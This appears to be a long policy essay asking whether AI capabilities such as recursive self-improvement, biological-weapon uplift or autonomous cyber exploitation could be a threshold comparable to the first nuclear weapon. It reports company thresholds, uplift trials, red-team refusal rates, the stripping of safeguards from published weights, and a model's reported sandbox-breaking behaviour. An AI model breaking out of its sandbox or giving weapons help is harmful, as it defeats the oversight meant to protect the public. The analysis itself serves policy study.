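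Cunningham and colleagues describe a case in which better algorithms help only when there is enough compute to use them. If the supply of chips stopped growing, progress would soon stop too, however clever the AI researchers were. They consider this case extreme, but they accept the milder claim that better algorithms help more when there is more compute, since algorithmic progress so far has helped large training runs more than small ones. Better AI also earns money that pays for more chips, which would eventually relieve the shortage. But factories and power stations take years to build, so the extra chips would arrive too late to matter in a recursion that lasted months.

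Recursive improvement could also slow once the easy problems are solved. If a training run has two equally expensive parts and AI can improve only one of them, even making that part free would only halve the cost of training. Cunningham and colleagues expect such cases to cause "growth spurts", in which progress speeds up until the unimproved part dominates the cost. They think spurts are most likely where a program can check the results, such as making a model run faster, and less likely where the goal is a new design that takes a long test to evaluate.

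The same reasoning applies to what the models learn. AI can improve quickly at mathematics and software because a computer can check the answers, so models can practise on problems they set themselves. In biology they may have to wait for laboratory results. Faster progress might therefore raise a few skills far above the rest. This might barely show in economic output figures, but a government would notice if one of those skills was breaking into computer networks.

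Chan and colleagues defend the possibility of a large speed-up with a thought experiment. If today's AI companies had a tenth as many researchers, or if their researchers thought ten times as slowly, progress would surely slow dramatically, so a much larger and faster workforce ought to speed it up. This argument is weaker than it sounds because, when extra workers add less and less, losing nine-tenths of them does far more harm than a tenfold increase does good.

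These obstacles do not rule out a recursion, but together they make a long one less likely than the simple r model suggests, because that model does not account for chips, data or delays.

### r and k

The feedback strength r resembles k, the multiplication factor in a nuclear chain reaction. Each process feeds on itself when its value is above 1 and dies down when it is below 1. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Mikhail Burtsev (2026), of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences, develops this comparison by defining a reproduction number for AI research. The number is the amount by which a gain in AI raises later research productivity, multiplied by the fraction of that gain that survives testing and deployment, and divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. When it exceeds 1, small gains grow from one development cycle to the next.

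The comparison with a nuclear chain reaction fails first on speed. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, borrows the term "generation time" from nuclear physics and epidemiology for the time one cycle of a feedback loop takes. The number of neutrons in a bomb can double 80 times in a millionth of a second. A training run can take three months or more, and 80 doublings at one every three months would take 20 years. Under Burtsev's formulas, with a reproduction number of 1.2 and a development cycle of six months, an extra gain in capability can't double faster than about every 23 months, however many researchers and chips a company adds. With a one-month cycle, it could double every four months.

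Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, also shows that capability can grow without limit in a finite time, as it does in the simplest mathematical models, only if the time between AI generations shrinks towards zero. He thinks this is very unlikely because training always takes some time. Growth could still be very rapid even if the time between generations stayed fixed. Developers already shorten it by improving existing models instead of training new ones, but nobody knows how far this can go.

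The crossing point is also much harder to locate in AI than in plutonium. According to Burtsev, the reproduction number can pass 1 at any level of capability, because it depends on how well a whole organisation turns better AI into better research. A company could pass 1 before anyone noticed an acceleration, while another could improve its models very quickly with more money and chips and still remain below 1. Testing a model's abilities would not show whether its developer had passed 1, so negotiators could not define the crossing point in a treaty as a test score.

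Both processes end. A bomb's chain reaction stops when the core expands and k drops below 1, by which time the weapon has released its energy. The equivalent of k for AI research could also fall back below 1 as the remaining improvements became harder to find. The gains by then would depend on how many improvements there were to find, which researchers can't know in advance.

The biggest difference for the balance of power is that a critical mass sits in one place and belongs to somebody, while self-sustaining AI progress might not. Burtsev shows that a group of laboratories can be above 1 together even when each is below 1 alone, because they learn from one another's papers, hire one another's staff and use one another's tools. A whole industry could then cross the threshold without any single company or state crossing it alone, and no state would be in the position of the first nuclear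 power.

### A change in the growth rate

A recursion would be a jump in the growth rate of capability, but nothing in the models makes capability itself jump when AIs take over the research. At the lower estimates of r, growth in the first year would be hard to tell from ordinary progress.

The nearest thing to a leap would come from the size of the new workforce. A leading company has thousands of human researchers. Chan and colleagues calculate that OpenAI has enough compute to generate about 10 trillion tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) per day. If an AI needs about half a million tokens to do one day of a researcher's work, OpenAI could run 20 million AI researchers. They say this estimate could be ten times too high or too low, and they assume that an expert-level AI would need no more compute to run than current models. Automating the last human task could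 make research several times faster within weeks, if that task had been holding up all the others. Research would not become thousands of times faster, because the AI researchers would duplicate one another's work and compete for chips.

People outside the company would see more abrupt progress, because models are released one at a time. By Cunningham and colleagues' figures, software improvements currently add about 7 index points a year, roughly half of the total rise. If they came ten times as fast, software alone would add about 70 points a year. A company that released a new model after seven weeks would then beat its previous one by almost 10 points, whereas a new record today typically adds 2. Most of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed expected companies to increasingly reserve their best research systems for internal use, which would make the first public jump larger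 and the start of the acceleration harder for rivals to detect.

Unlike the first bomb, a recursion would take place over months or years. The leading models would improve much faster than before, so the same lag in months would leave rivals much further behind in ability. This could still be a step change in strategic value under the definition used here, which includes a sudden rise in the rate of growth. The evidence to late 2026 suggests that such a change is possible, but the odds are very uncertain. The best estimates of feedback strength are only slightly above 1, and the rough test of current systems puts them below the point at which progress sustains itself.

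## Could help with building weapons be the threshold?

An AI system that can't design its successor may still change what its users can threaten by helping them make a weapon. Some groups that want a biological weapon, or the means to shut down a power grid, have the money but lack the skill. A model that supplied the skill would give such a group an ability it didn't have a month earlier, and to that group the change would look much like getting a first bomb. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that terrorists could then carry out attacks that only great powers have been capable of.

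The argument holds even if capability grows without jumps. Making a weapon takes many steps, as the simulated 32-step attack did, so a model could be only slightly better than its predecessor and still be the first that is good enough to help build one. AI companies have promised to tighten their safeguards when a model reaches that point, so they have tried to test whether any has.

### Four lines

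Anthropic built its safety policy on "if-then" commitments, under which the company introduces stricter safeguards if a model exceeds a certain level of capability. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has one threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, usually called CB-1, and another for novel ones, usually called CB-2. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses two levels, High and Critical, for each kind of risk. The table gives its levels for cybersecurity.

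| Line | What a model must be able to do | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Significantly help people with a basic technical background to make or obtain, and use, a known weapon that could do catastrophic damage | Treated as crossed |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Stand in for a world-leading specialist, so that a well-funded team could develop and use a novel weapon | Not crossed |
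| OpenAI, High | Remove a bottleneck to large-scale cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Treated as reached since February 2026 |
| OpenAI, Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a goal | Reached by GPT-6 Astra |

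Anthropic's CB-2 threshold concerns weapons capable of harm comparable to the COVID-19 pandemic or worse. The team building one might have millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from leading universities, but only hundreds of people in the world have the expertise it would otherwise need to recruit.

These lines are conventions, like the 20 per cent boundary for enriched uranium, but they are much vaguer. An inspector can weigh 8 kg of plutonium, but neither company has published a figure for how much help is "significant" or how many systems count as "many".

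The measured help also depends on the baseline. For novel weapons, Anthropic compares a model's help with what a team could do with AI no better than the best of 2023, so improvements since then add up. If it compared each model with the one released two months earlier, the help would nearly always look small, and a series of small improvements could take models past any threshold without triggering a warning.

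Companies can also reword their thresholds. According to Anthropic's (2026) version history, the company added a threshold in March 2025 for models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs" develop such weapons. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that the wording later referred to moderately resourced teams backed by experts, and that since May 2026 a model has had to replace a specialist's expertise to meet the threshold. Anthropic calls the May change a clarification, but it probably raised the threshold, because replacing an expert is harder than helping a team that already has one.

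### When a company "cannot rule out" a crossing

A company can conclude that a model is below the threshold only if the model fails at something a dangerous model could do. As models pass more tests, the company runs out of such failures to cite. It may then announce that it "cannot rule out" that a model has crossed the threshold and apply the stricter safeguards without confirming that it has, which policy specialists call a precautionary designation.

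Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* (2025) describes trials of how much Opus 4 helped people plan how to acquire a biological weapon, along with virology tests and sessions in which experts tried to get dangerous help from the model. Anthropic had not shown that Opus 4 could enable a beginner to make a working weapon, but it couldn't rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. It therefore released Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 protections, which include programs that screen conversations for dangerous requests.

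Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research includes a number, and a model can cross it by helping to double the rate of AI progress. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), thezvi cited an estimate that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.88, with a 95 per cent range of 1.62 to 2.28. In 32 of 100 recalculations, the factor was 2 or more. Anthropic first judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 fell short of the threshold, but the day after releasing the model, it told prospective investors that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models.

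The date on which a company announces that a model has crossed the threshold depends on the quality of its tests as well as on the model. A cautious company with weak tests will announce a crossing early, while a company that waits for proof may announce it after the danger has begun. Either date may differ from the one on which the balance of power changes.

### Beginners in a laboratory

The best public evidence on CB-1 comes from a randomised trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience and worked on five tasks in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Together the tasks modelled the work of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. Staff gave safety training and stated the goals but offered no instructions. Of the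 participants, 77 were randomly assigned to a group that could use the internet and the leading AI models, with the models' safety filters turned off. The other 76 had only the internet. The assessors did not know who was in which group.

Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) completed the three tasks that formed the core sequence. With so few successes the comparison is very weak, and two more successes in the AI group would have reversed the order. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40 and 19 per cent. At the rates they saw, their trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

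They therefore pooled the results from all the tasks in a later analysis, which suggests that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 per cent interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with a modest hindrance or a substantial benefit, but not with a tenfold gain. People with AI also got further into the work, and at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people with AI than without it reached that step.

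The estimated gain from AI did not compound over the sequence of tasks the way it would if success on each task were independent. It was 1.32 for the core sequence, slightly lower than for a single task, although both figures are noisy. The tasks are probably not independent, because the same capable people tend to succeed at all of them, with or without AI.

The models often gave wrong answers on the hardest task, and beginners struggle to recognise them. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Better models should make fewer mistakes, but watching somebody's hands may remain the best way to learn some skills. The trial also did not test the obstacles of obtaining the materials and setting up a laboratory.

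The trial's main weakness now is its age. The strongest models the participants used came out in August 2025, and the best score on the Epoch index has since risen from 150 to 173. Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models. The result is good evidence that AI had not given beginners a sudden new ability by mid-2025, but we can't conclude from it that this is still true.

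### Experts and novel weapons

For CB-2, Anthropic relies on exercises with specialists. In its tests of Mythos 5.2, quoted by thezvi, expert teams had 16 hours to work on a scenario about either rare-earth elements or viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that a team would have needed 15 working days to produce the same work without the model, up from 8.4 days for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 thought they could not have finished in time without Mythos 5.2.

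But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was very good at searching the literature and at computation, but bad at judging which ideas were new and which technical details mattered. CB-2 depends on that judgement, because a team would otherwise hire a leading specialist to provide it. The model's speed nearly doubled from one version to the next while the plans stayed poor, so time saved may be a bad guide to how close a model is to the threshold.

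thezvi agrees that the model has not crossed CB-2, but complains that Anthropic hasn't said what result would have counted as a crossing. He expects that some future model will bring a step change, when somebody finds a way around the models' characteristic failures, and he doubts that exercises like this one will reveal it in advance. This seems right. If one missing skill is holding back all the others, tests of the others will show steady progress until the missing skill arrives.

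### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

Progress in cyberattacks has been faster and easier to measure. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the UK AI Security Institute's simulated 32-step attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and, in a later round, 6 of 10. If every step had to succeed, these rates would correspond to a reliability of about 96.3 and then 98.4 per cent per step. But with only ten attempts per round, chance would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time, even if the model's true success rate had been the same in both.

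In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI's earlier models had all been at High or below. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI designated Astra its first Critical model.

OpenAI gave three main pieces of evidence. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and, while taking it, found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Finally, experts set Astra to work on a hardened web browser and a hardened operating system. It found unknown flaws and built working attacks in both.

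This is stronger evidence than any available for biology, because a working attack is the danger itself rather than a stand-in for it. But the published evidence covers one browser and one operating system, while the definition refers to many critical systems. OpenAI also wrote the definition, ran the tests and made the decision.

Anthropic has a similar threshold, called Tier 2, for models that can run entire cyber operations alone, develop new means of attack and adapt to stay inside a network. In November, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed this threshold. Yet Mythos 5.2 is newer than Astra and very strong at cyber work. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), it rediscovered 89.6 per cent of 1,829 known software flaws in Anthropic's own test, against 81.3 per cent for Opus 5.5. The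 two verdicts probably differ because a model can meet OpenAI's definition by finding and exploiting flaws, whereas Anthropic's requires it to manage a whole operation.

A Critical model also differs from a first bomb in that OpenAI treats the designation as the point at which a product needs stronger safeguards. Two days after the designation, it released Astra, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls the most capable model it had broadly deployed. It restricted the advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and warned customers that the new safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security (Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported the same warning).

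### Whose first weapon?

Uplift, the amount by which AI raises somebody's chance of completing a harmful task, is largest for people who would otherwise fail. A state that already knows how to make a nerve agent gains almost nothing from a model that can explain it. The United States had an offensive biological weapons programme until 1969, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret one after signing the 1972 treaty that banned them. Neither programme changed the balance between the two countries as nuclear weapons had. Biological weapons act slowly, are hard to aim, and may infect the side that uses them. Crossing CB-1 therefore matters very little for rivalry between major powers.

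CB-1 matters a great deal for small groups, but the danger from them grows gradually even if each group's ability jumps. If 100 groups each have a 1 per cent chance of making a weapon, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63 per cent. If AI multiplies each group's chance by 1.42, the trial's central estimate, the figure rises to 76 per cent. Groups also differ in skill and money, so they would become able to succeed at different times, with different models. The overall risk to society would rise with no single moment comparable to July 1945.

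Horowitz and Kahn make a related point about states. They regard AI as one of several things that make it easier for a country to acquire such weapons, alongside having more physics PhDs, and nobody regulates degrees as weapons. The comparison works for countries, but less well for a small group that couldn't recruit a physicist. A university takes years to train one, whereas a company can run another copy of a model at once. A physicist may also refuse to help or report the group to the police.

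CB-2 is more relevant to states, because a novel weapon is by definition one that nobody has. States may be interested. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*, adds that state-backed research groups were among the users. This shows that people with institutional backing think the help is worth having, but not that the model let them do anything new.

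The difference between weak and strong actors also affects diplomacy. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that every government has an interest in keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists, including governments that are racing each other. The United States and the Soviet Union could both support the NPT because neither expected to lose by it, and rivals could agree on a limit of this kind for the same reason.

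### Is cyber the exception?

Cyberattacks are the most plausible case in which strong states might also gain something new. They need no rare materials. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, point out that armed drones soon run out of fuel and ammunition, while software that attacks networks can copy itself and carry on. Dubber and Lazar expect states to want such software as a threat against electricity, fuel and water supplies, and think it would appeal most to smaller powers that can't afford nuclear weapons. Such a state could set up a system that retaliates automatically if an enemy destroys its government, which would give it something like a nuclear deterrent. When they wrote, there was no public evidence that anybody had deployed a fully autonomous system of this kind.

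Past cyberweapons were poor substitutes for bombs. The Stuxnet worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked centrifuges at Natanz around 2010, but Iran replaced them and later accumulated its 440 kg of highly enriched uranium. Cyberweapons are also hard to use as a threat, because a demonstration attack shows the defender which flaw to repair. A nuclear test proves that a bomb works without making the design any less effective.

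AI weakens that last objection. A state with a model that keeps finding new flaws can afford to reveal one, because it owns the means of finding more. And it may not need much of a lead. An unnamed security firm told Anthropic that one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos 5.2 found had escaped every other leading model it tried. Suppose a defender uses the best of those other models and fixes everything it finds, and that each flaw the attacker's model can find has a one in six chance of remaining. The chance that the attacker has at least one way in is

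1 − (5/6)ⁿ

where n is the number of such flaws in the target to begin with. With one flaw the chance is 17 per cent, with 10 it is 84 per cent, and with 25 it is 99 per cent. Against a large enough piece of software, a model that finds only a little more than its rivals nearly always finds something they missed.

The calculation overstates what an attacker could do. Many bugs are useless for breaking in, other tools may catch flaws that one model misses, and breaking into one program is far from enough to shut down a power grid. The same models also help defenders. Mozilla's engineers have used successive versions of Claude to repair the Firefox browser, and they report that each round has left fewer and subtler bugs, though Mythos 5.2 still found roughly twice as many as Mythos 5.1.

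On balance, cyber is an exception to the rule that AI uplift matters only to weak actors, because it also helps strong states, though so far only with spying and sabotage. No government has publicly used an AI system to force a rival to give something up. A state that could reliably disable a rival's air defences or power supply whenever it chose would have crossed a threshold much closer to that of the first nuclear weapon, but we can't judge from ExploitBench or simulated networks how near that ability is.

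### Training a model and releasing it

While a developer keeps a model's weights on its own computers, it can limit which of the model's abilities each user can access. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same model with different safeguards. If a Fable user asks for help with breaking into a system, Anthropic passes the request to an older and weaker model, and organisations must apply for the fuller version. In early testing Fable 5.2 blocked about 60 per cent fewer cybersecurity requests than Fable 5.1, though Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. Because such filters work separately from the model, a developer can tighten or relax them without training a new one.

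These controls do not always work. When OpenAI tested its models with attempts to trick them into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent. But a company can add more filters, close accounts or withdraw a model altogether.

Publishing a model's weights ends the developer's control over its use. Anyone can copy the weights, remove the safeguards with a little more training, as Klyman and Piliero noted, and run the model where no company can monitor it. The developer can't recall it. Training improves one developer's best model by a little, whereas publication expands unrestricted access from a few hundred people to anyone with the hardware. Publication also happens in public on a definite date. Nuclear history has no equivalent, since no state could give every group in the world a working bomb on the same day.

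So release is the sharper event, at least for weak actors, but the difference shrinks when open models appear regularly. The best open models have recently run about four months behind the best closed ones, and each is usually only somewhat better than the open model before it. The first release to give the public a skill that no earlier open model had would matter, but a second one a month later would add very little. Horowitz and Kahn argue that easy copying is one reason nonproliferation can't work for AI. It is a good reason to doubt controls imposed after publication, but it makes the decision to publish more important.

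A delay is also useful even if publication follows. OpenAI plans to widen access to Astra's cyber functions for defensive use first, and Anthropic already lets business customers scan their own code with Mythos 5.2. The eventual public copy can't exploit any flaw that defenders repair during the delay. Delay gives less protection in biology, because nobody can immunize a population in four months.

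Stealing a model's weights would spread its abilities almost as thoroughly as publishing them, though a thief would probably share the weights with fewer people and would have no reason to announce the date of the theft. A state that stole them would gain in one night an ability that had taken its rival months and a great deal of compute to build. For models past CB-2, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry adopt security at roughly the fourth of the five levels defined by the research organisation RAND, so that even well-funded attackers would be unlikely to cause catastrophic harm with stolen weights.

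## Would the first to cross a threshold keep its advantage?

A state gains little from crossing a threshold first if its rivals cross it a few weeks later or steal its model. To matter as the first nuclear weapon did, an AI system would have to change the balance of power between states for long enough that its owner could act on the change. The largest proposed change is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough for its holder to overcome all its rivals.

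### Routes to dominance

Hendrycks and colleagues describe two advantages, and the strategic monopoly they fear is the larger. A state with the smaller one, "subnuclear dominance", could subdue its adversaries in most respects but would still have to fear their nuclear weapons.

The most direct route to a monopoly is to disable rivals' nuclear forces. Another route is to develop a new weapon. Proposed candidates include devices that burn out electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, and a "fog of war machine" that would flood enemy commanders with false information. Some argue that the decisive weapon may be one nobody has thought of, because superintelligence would speed up all military research.

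The economic route is slower. AI agents that do skilled work turn capital into labour, so a country's strength would come to depend on how good its AI is and how many chips it has to run that AI. A country whose economy grew faster than its rivals' for several years could then outproduce them in everything, including weapons.

Oscar Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, written at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes how the first state to automate AI research might quickly widen a small lead. It could then use that lead to interfere with its rivals' AI projects and build up an economic and eventually a military advantage. But Delaney doesn't think this happens at any particular level of AI. In his view, reaching artificial superintelligence (ASI) a week before China would not give the United States supremacy, and China would probably keep its position as long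 as its AI stayed nearly as good.

In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) make a similar point. They argue that people who want their country to win an AI race seem to imagine a level of capability that would let it dominate rivals even one level below. They find it at least as plausible that a state would need to be at level 30 while its rivals were at level 15 to dominate them. The numbers are only an illustration, but if each level were one new record on the Epoch Capabilities Index, typically about 2 points, fifteen levels would be about two years of progress at the recent pace. Since 2023, Chinese models have never trailed American ones by more than 14 months.

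On this view, the AI equivalent of a first bomb would be a lead of a certain size, which a state could reach and then lose. A state with a bomb, by contrast, still has it after its neighbour builds one.

### Can AI cancel a nuclear deterrent?

The political scientist James Fearon makes the opposing case in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). He argues that nuclear weapons changed world politics because they let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army, and that AI would undo this only if it let its owner destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons in a surprise attack or build a nearly perfect defence against them. He thinks neither is likely, even for superintelligence.

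A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried weapons at the same time. If a rival has 100 hidden launchers and an attacker destroys each with 99 per cent reliability, the chance that none survives is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 per cent. At 99.9 per cent reliability it is 90 per cent, which still leaves a one in ten chance of losing a city. The attacker also couldn't know its reliability in advance, because nobody can rehearse such a strike, whereas the United States could test its first bomb in a desert.

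The calculation assumes that each launcher survives or fails independently. A cyberattack on the network that carries launch orders is more worrying because it could disable all of them at once. Fearon replies that the effect would be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. States already keep nuclear systems largely separate from outside networks and could separate them further. Delaney agrees about the separation. He also considers a more exotic attack, in which tiny drones block missile launchers with small explosions, and expects it to leave perhaps dozens of warheads ready to fire.

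Perfect defence looks even harder. A state that feared better missile defences could add decoys, use missiles that change course unpredictably, or smuggle bombs into enemy cities in advance. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a nuclear warhead, apparently in part because of American missile defences. A colleague suggested to Fearon that if AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, the nuclear powers could put missile submarines in Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, where enemy submarine hunters couldn't follow.

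In an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute, the defence analyst Iskander Rehman describes a long contest between hiding and finding. AI could help the finder by picking out tiny temperature differences or a submarine's wake. It could also help the hider by steering underwater drones that imitate a missile submarine or by inserting fake images into a satellite's feed. Rehman expects that any decisive lead may be both fleeting and hard to assess at the time. Even a fleeting lead could be useful, since a first strike could be over within hours. The difficulty of assessing a lead is a better protection against such a strike than its short duration, because a government that can't tell whether it is ahead would risk its own cities by attacking.

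The weak point in this case is timing. New submarines take years to build, and even decoys take months, so a rival could be exposed for a while if AI suddenly made its weapons easier to find. Fearon accepts that AI could make a first strike more likely to succeed against forces that stayed the same. But the attacker would also need new sensors and missiles, and it would have to find nearly all of the defender's weapons, while the defender has to save only a few. This favours the defender, at least when its forces are well hidden to begin with. A state with a small arsenal at known sites would be much more vulnerable.

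### What a nuclear state could still lose

On the economic route, Fearon points to North Korea, which has 2 per cent of China's population and a minuscule economy but is quite secure against invasion by anyone because it has nuclear weapons. Before 1945, a country's safety depended on the size of its armed forces and therefore on its wealth. Fearon compares conflicts then to wrestling matches, which the stronger side tends to win. He says conflicts between nuclear states are more like auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more can win.

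North Korea also shows what a nuclear deterrent does not protect. Delaney counts China as nearly disempowered if the Communist Party lost power or the country stopped being a great power. If China were in North Korea's position, it would meet the second condition even with every warhead intact. It would be safe from invasion but would have lost allies, markets and influence over events in Asia. Chinese leaders might take great risks to avoid that.

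Fearon accepts that smaller gains are possible. Better targeting might help a state seize territory that its enemy didn't think worth a nuclear war. His example is a Chinese attack on American forces at the start of a war over Taiwan. A state that could find every intrusion in its own networks while disabling the enemy's communications might greatly strengthen its conventional forces, at least in the short run. He guesses that AI would favour defenders overall, because attackers have to expose themselves by crossing open ground.

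This makes subnuclear dominance the more plausible advantage for one nuclear power to gain over another. It would be valuable, but the American nuclear monopoly isn't an encouraging precedent, because it did not let the United States dictate terms to the Soviet Union.

### How far behind are the followers?

The American nuclear monopoly lasted 49 months, while Chinese AI models have trailed American ones by an average of about seven months. According to The Decoder, the leading model has typically kept its place for about seven weeks, and OpenAI's o1 held the longest lead since GPT-4's, at just over three months.

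The seven-week figure describes companies. By Epoch AI's count, every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States, and the 2026 record-holders mentioned earlier are also American, so the lead has passed back and forth between firms in one country. The figure shows how quickly ideas and staff move within an industry, but it isn't evidence that a state would lose its lead in seven weeks. The United States has now been ahead of China in AI for almost as long as it was the only nuclear power, though its lead is much less than a monopoly because China has had usable models throughout.

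The gap between open-weight models and the best closed systems shows how far anyone with the hardware is behind the frontier. According to Epoch AI, open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026, which corresponds to 8 points on the index. At the frontier's pace of 14 points a year, however, an 8-point rise would take nearly seven months, not four. The mismatch is probably partly because closed models improve in steps, so the first one to overtake an open model's score often overshoots it.

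Other measurements suggest a longer lag. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 finding that the best open model in cyber work, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind the best closed models. On a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, open models were about seven months behind. The forum post *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers can't train on, and suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also warns that the private results may exaggerate the gap, because testers often run open models through outside providers that may degrade their performance.

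A model that lags by half a year can still do harm. When engineers repair a flaw in the Firefox browser, the repair becomes public before users receive it. GLM-5.3 turned such repairs into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each (Epoch AI, October 2026). The owner of a stronger model may find a flaw first, but publishing the repair helps a weaker model find it too.

### A four-month lead

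Suppose that AI capability doubles every four months, close to METR's estimate for the time horizon. A rival four months behind is then behind by a factor of 2. Now suppose the leader automates its AI research and advances five times as fast for four months, while the rival carries on as before. The leader's systems double five times, which makes them 32 times as capable, and the rival's double once. With the original factor of 2, the leader ends up

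2 × 32 / 2 = 32

times ahead. If the rival had made no progress at all, the figure would be 64.

In general, if d is the doubling time, L is the rival's lag, and the leader and the rival advance at s and q times the normal speed for T months, the lead becomes

2^((L + (s − q) × T) / d)

The table applies this to several cases. In every case the rival starts four months behind.

| What happens | Lead after 4 months | Lead after 8 months |
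|---|---|---|
| Neither side speeds up | 2× | 2× |
| Leader goes 5 times as fast for 4 months, then returns to normal; rival never speeds up | 32× | 32× |
| Same, but the rival learns enough from the leader to go 3 times as fast in the first 4 months | 8× | 8× |
| Same sprint by the leader, and the rival makes its own sprint 4 months later | 32× | 2× |
| Leader keeps going 5 times as fast, and the rival does the same from 4 months on | 32× | 32× |
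| Leader keeps going 5 times as fast; rival never speeds up | 32× | 512× |

The result depends most on what the rival does. If the rival sprints four months after the leader, the leader has by the eighth month lost everything it gained. Its lead is greater than 8 for only four months in the middle, so it would have to act within that time. This pattern is likely if automated research runs into diminishing returns, because the rival would then speed up while the leader slowed down.

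The lead also grows exponentially with the rival's starting lag. A rival that is L months behind reaches the leader's starting point L months later, and by then the lead has grown to a factor of 2^(sL/d). With s at 5 and d at 4 months, a lag of seven weeks grows to a lead of 4, a lag of four months to 32, and a lag of seven months to about 430. A speed-up would therefore tend to separate the United States from China much more than it would separate two American companies, provided the leader could sustain it for the full seven months.

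Research feedback may not be strong enough to make anyone five times as fast. Even if it is, the example depends on the doubtful assumptions that the rival has to catch up on its own and that 32 times the capability brings roughly 32 times the power.

### Ways to catch up

Followers usually advance faster than leaders because they know what works. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a better one. This requires access to the better model, so if a company kept its strongest research systems for itself, as most of the AI researchers interviewed in 2025 expected, rivals could distill only the weaker models it sold.

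Even then, a state that stole the leader's weights at the end of the four-month sprint would erase the 32-fold lead in model quality overnight. In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reported that AI companies were generally thought to have reached only the second or third of RAND's five security levels, and that no quick fix would get them to the fourth or fifth within a few months.

Stealing a model's weights would not reduce the leader's advantage in chips. Delaney notes that China's shortage of computing power might keep it uncompetitive even with the same models as the United States. A thief with a fifth of the leader's chips could run a fifth as many AI researchers, so it would soon fall behind again if progress depended on their work. Chips are also much harder to steal than weights, and building more of them takes years. A lead in chips is therefore likely to last longer than a lead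 in models.

A rival can also slow the leader down. Hendrycks and colleagues think the great powers are already in a condition they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which any state that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence can expect others to sabotage its project, by means ranging from cyberattacks to missile strikes on data centres. Delaney breaks this argument into three claims. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to disempower it, a 60 per cent chance that China would then delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The product is about 25 per cent.

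Those are one analyst's guesses, but a six-month delay would wipe out most of the average measured American lead over China. The United States might carry on in underground or widely scattered data centres, and it could use the same methods against Chinese ones, so sabotage might shorten the lead or lengthen it.

### Turning capability into power

The main objection to the assumption that capability converts into power comes from Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who studies how technologies spread. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, he expects a broadly useful technology to spread slowly. Rehman summarises him as arguing that a state's ability to absorb such a technology often matters more than its ability to invent it. Ding and Allan Dafoe have also argued that AI is unlikely to turn quickly into military dominance. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, they hold that military strength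 depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones.

If this is right, the state that invents a powerful AI system may not be the one that gains most from it. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND and Perry World House collection, suggests that Chinese leaders might be content to let the Americans get there first. They could then use spies to obtain the research and use it more effectively than its inventors. Fearon similarly thinks the biggest military effects may come from using AI to make a state's arms industry far more efficient. That requires factories, trained operators and settled political disputes, which a better model can't provide by itself.

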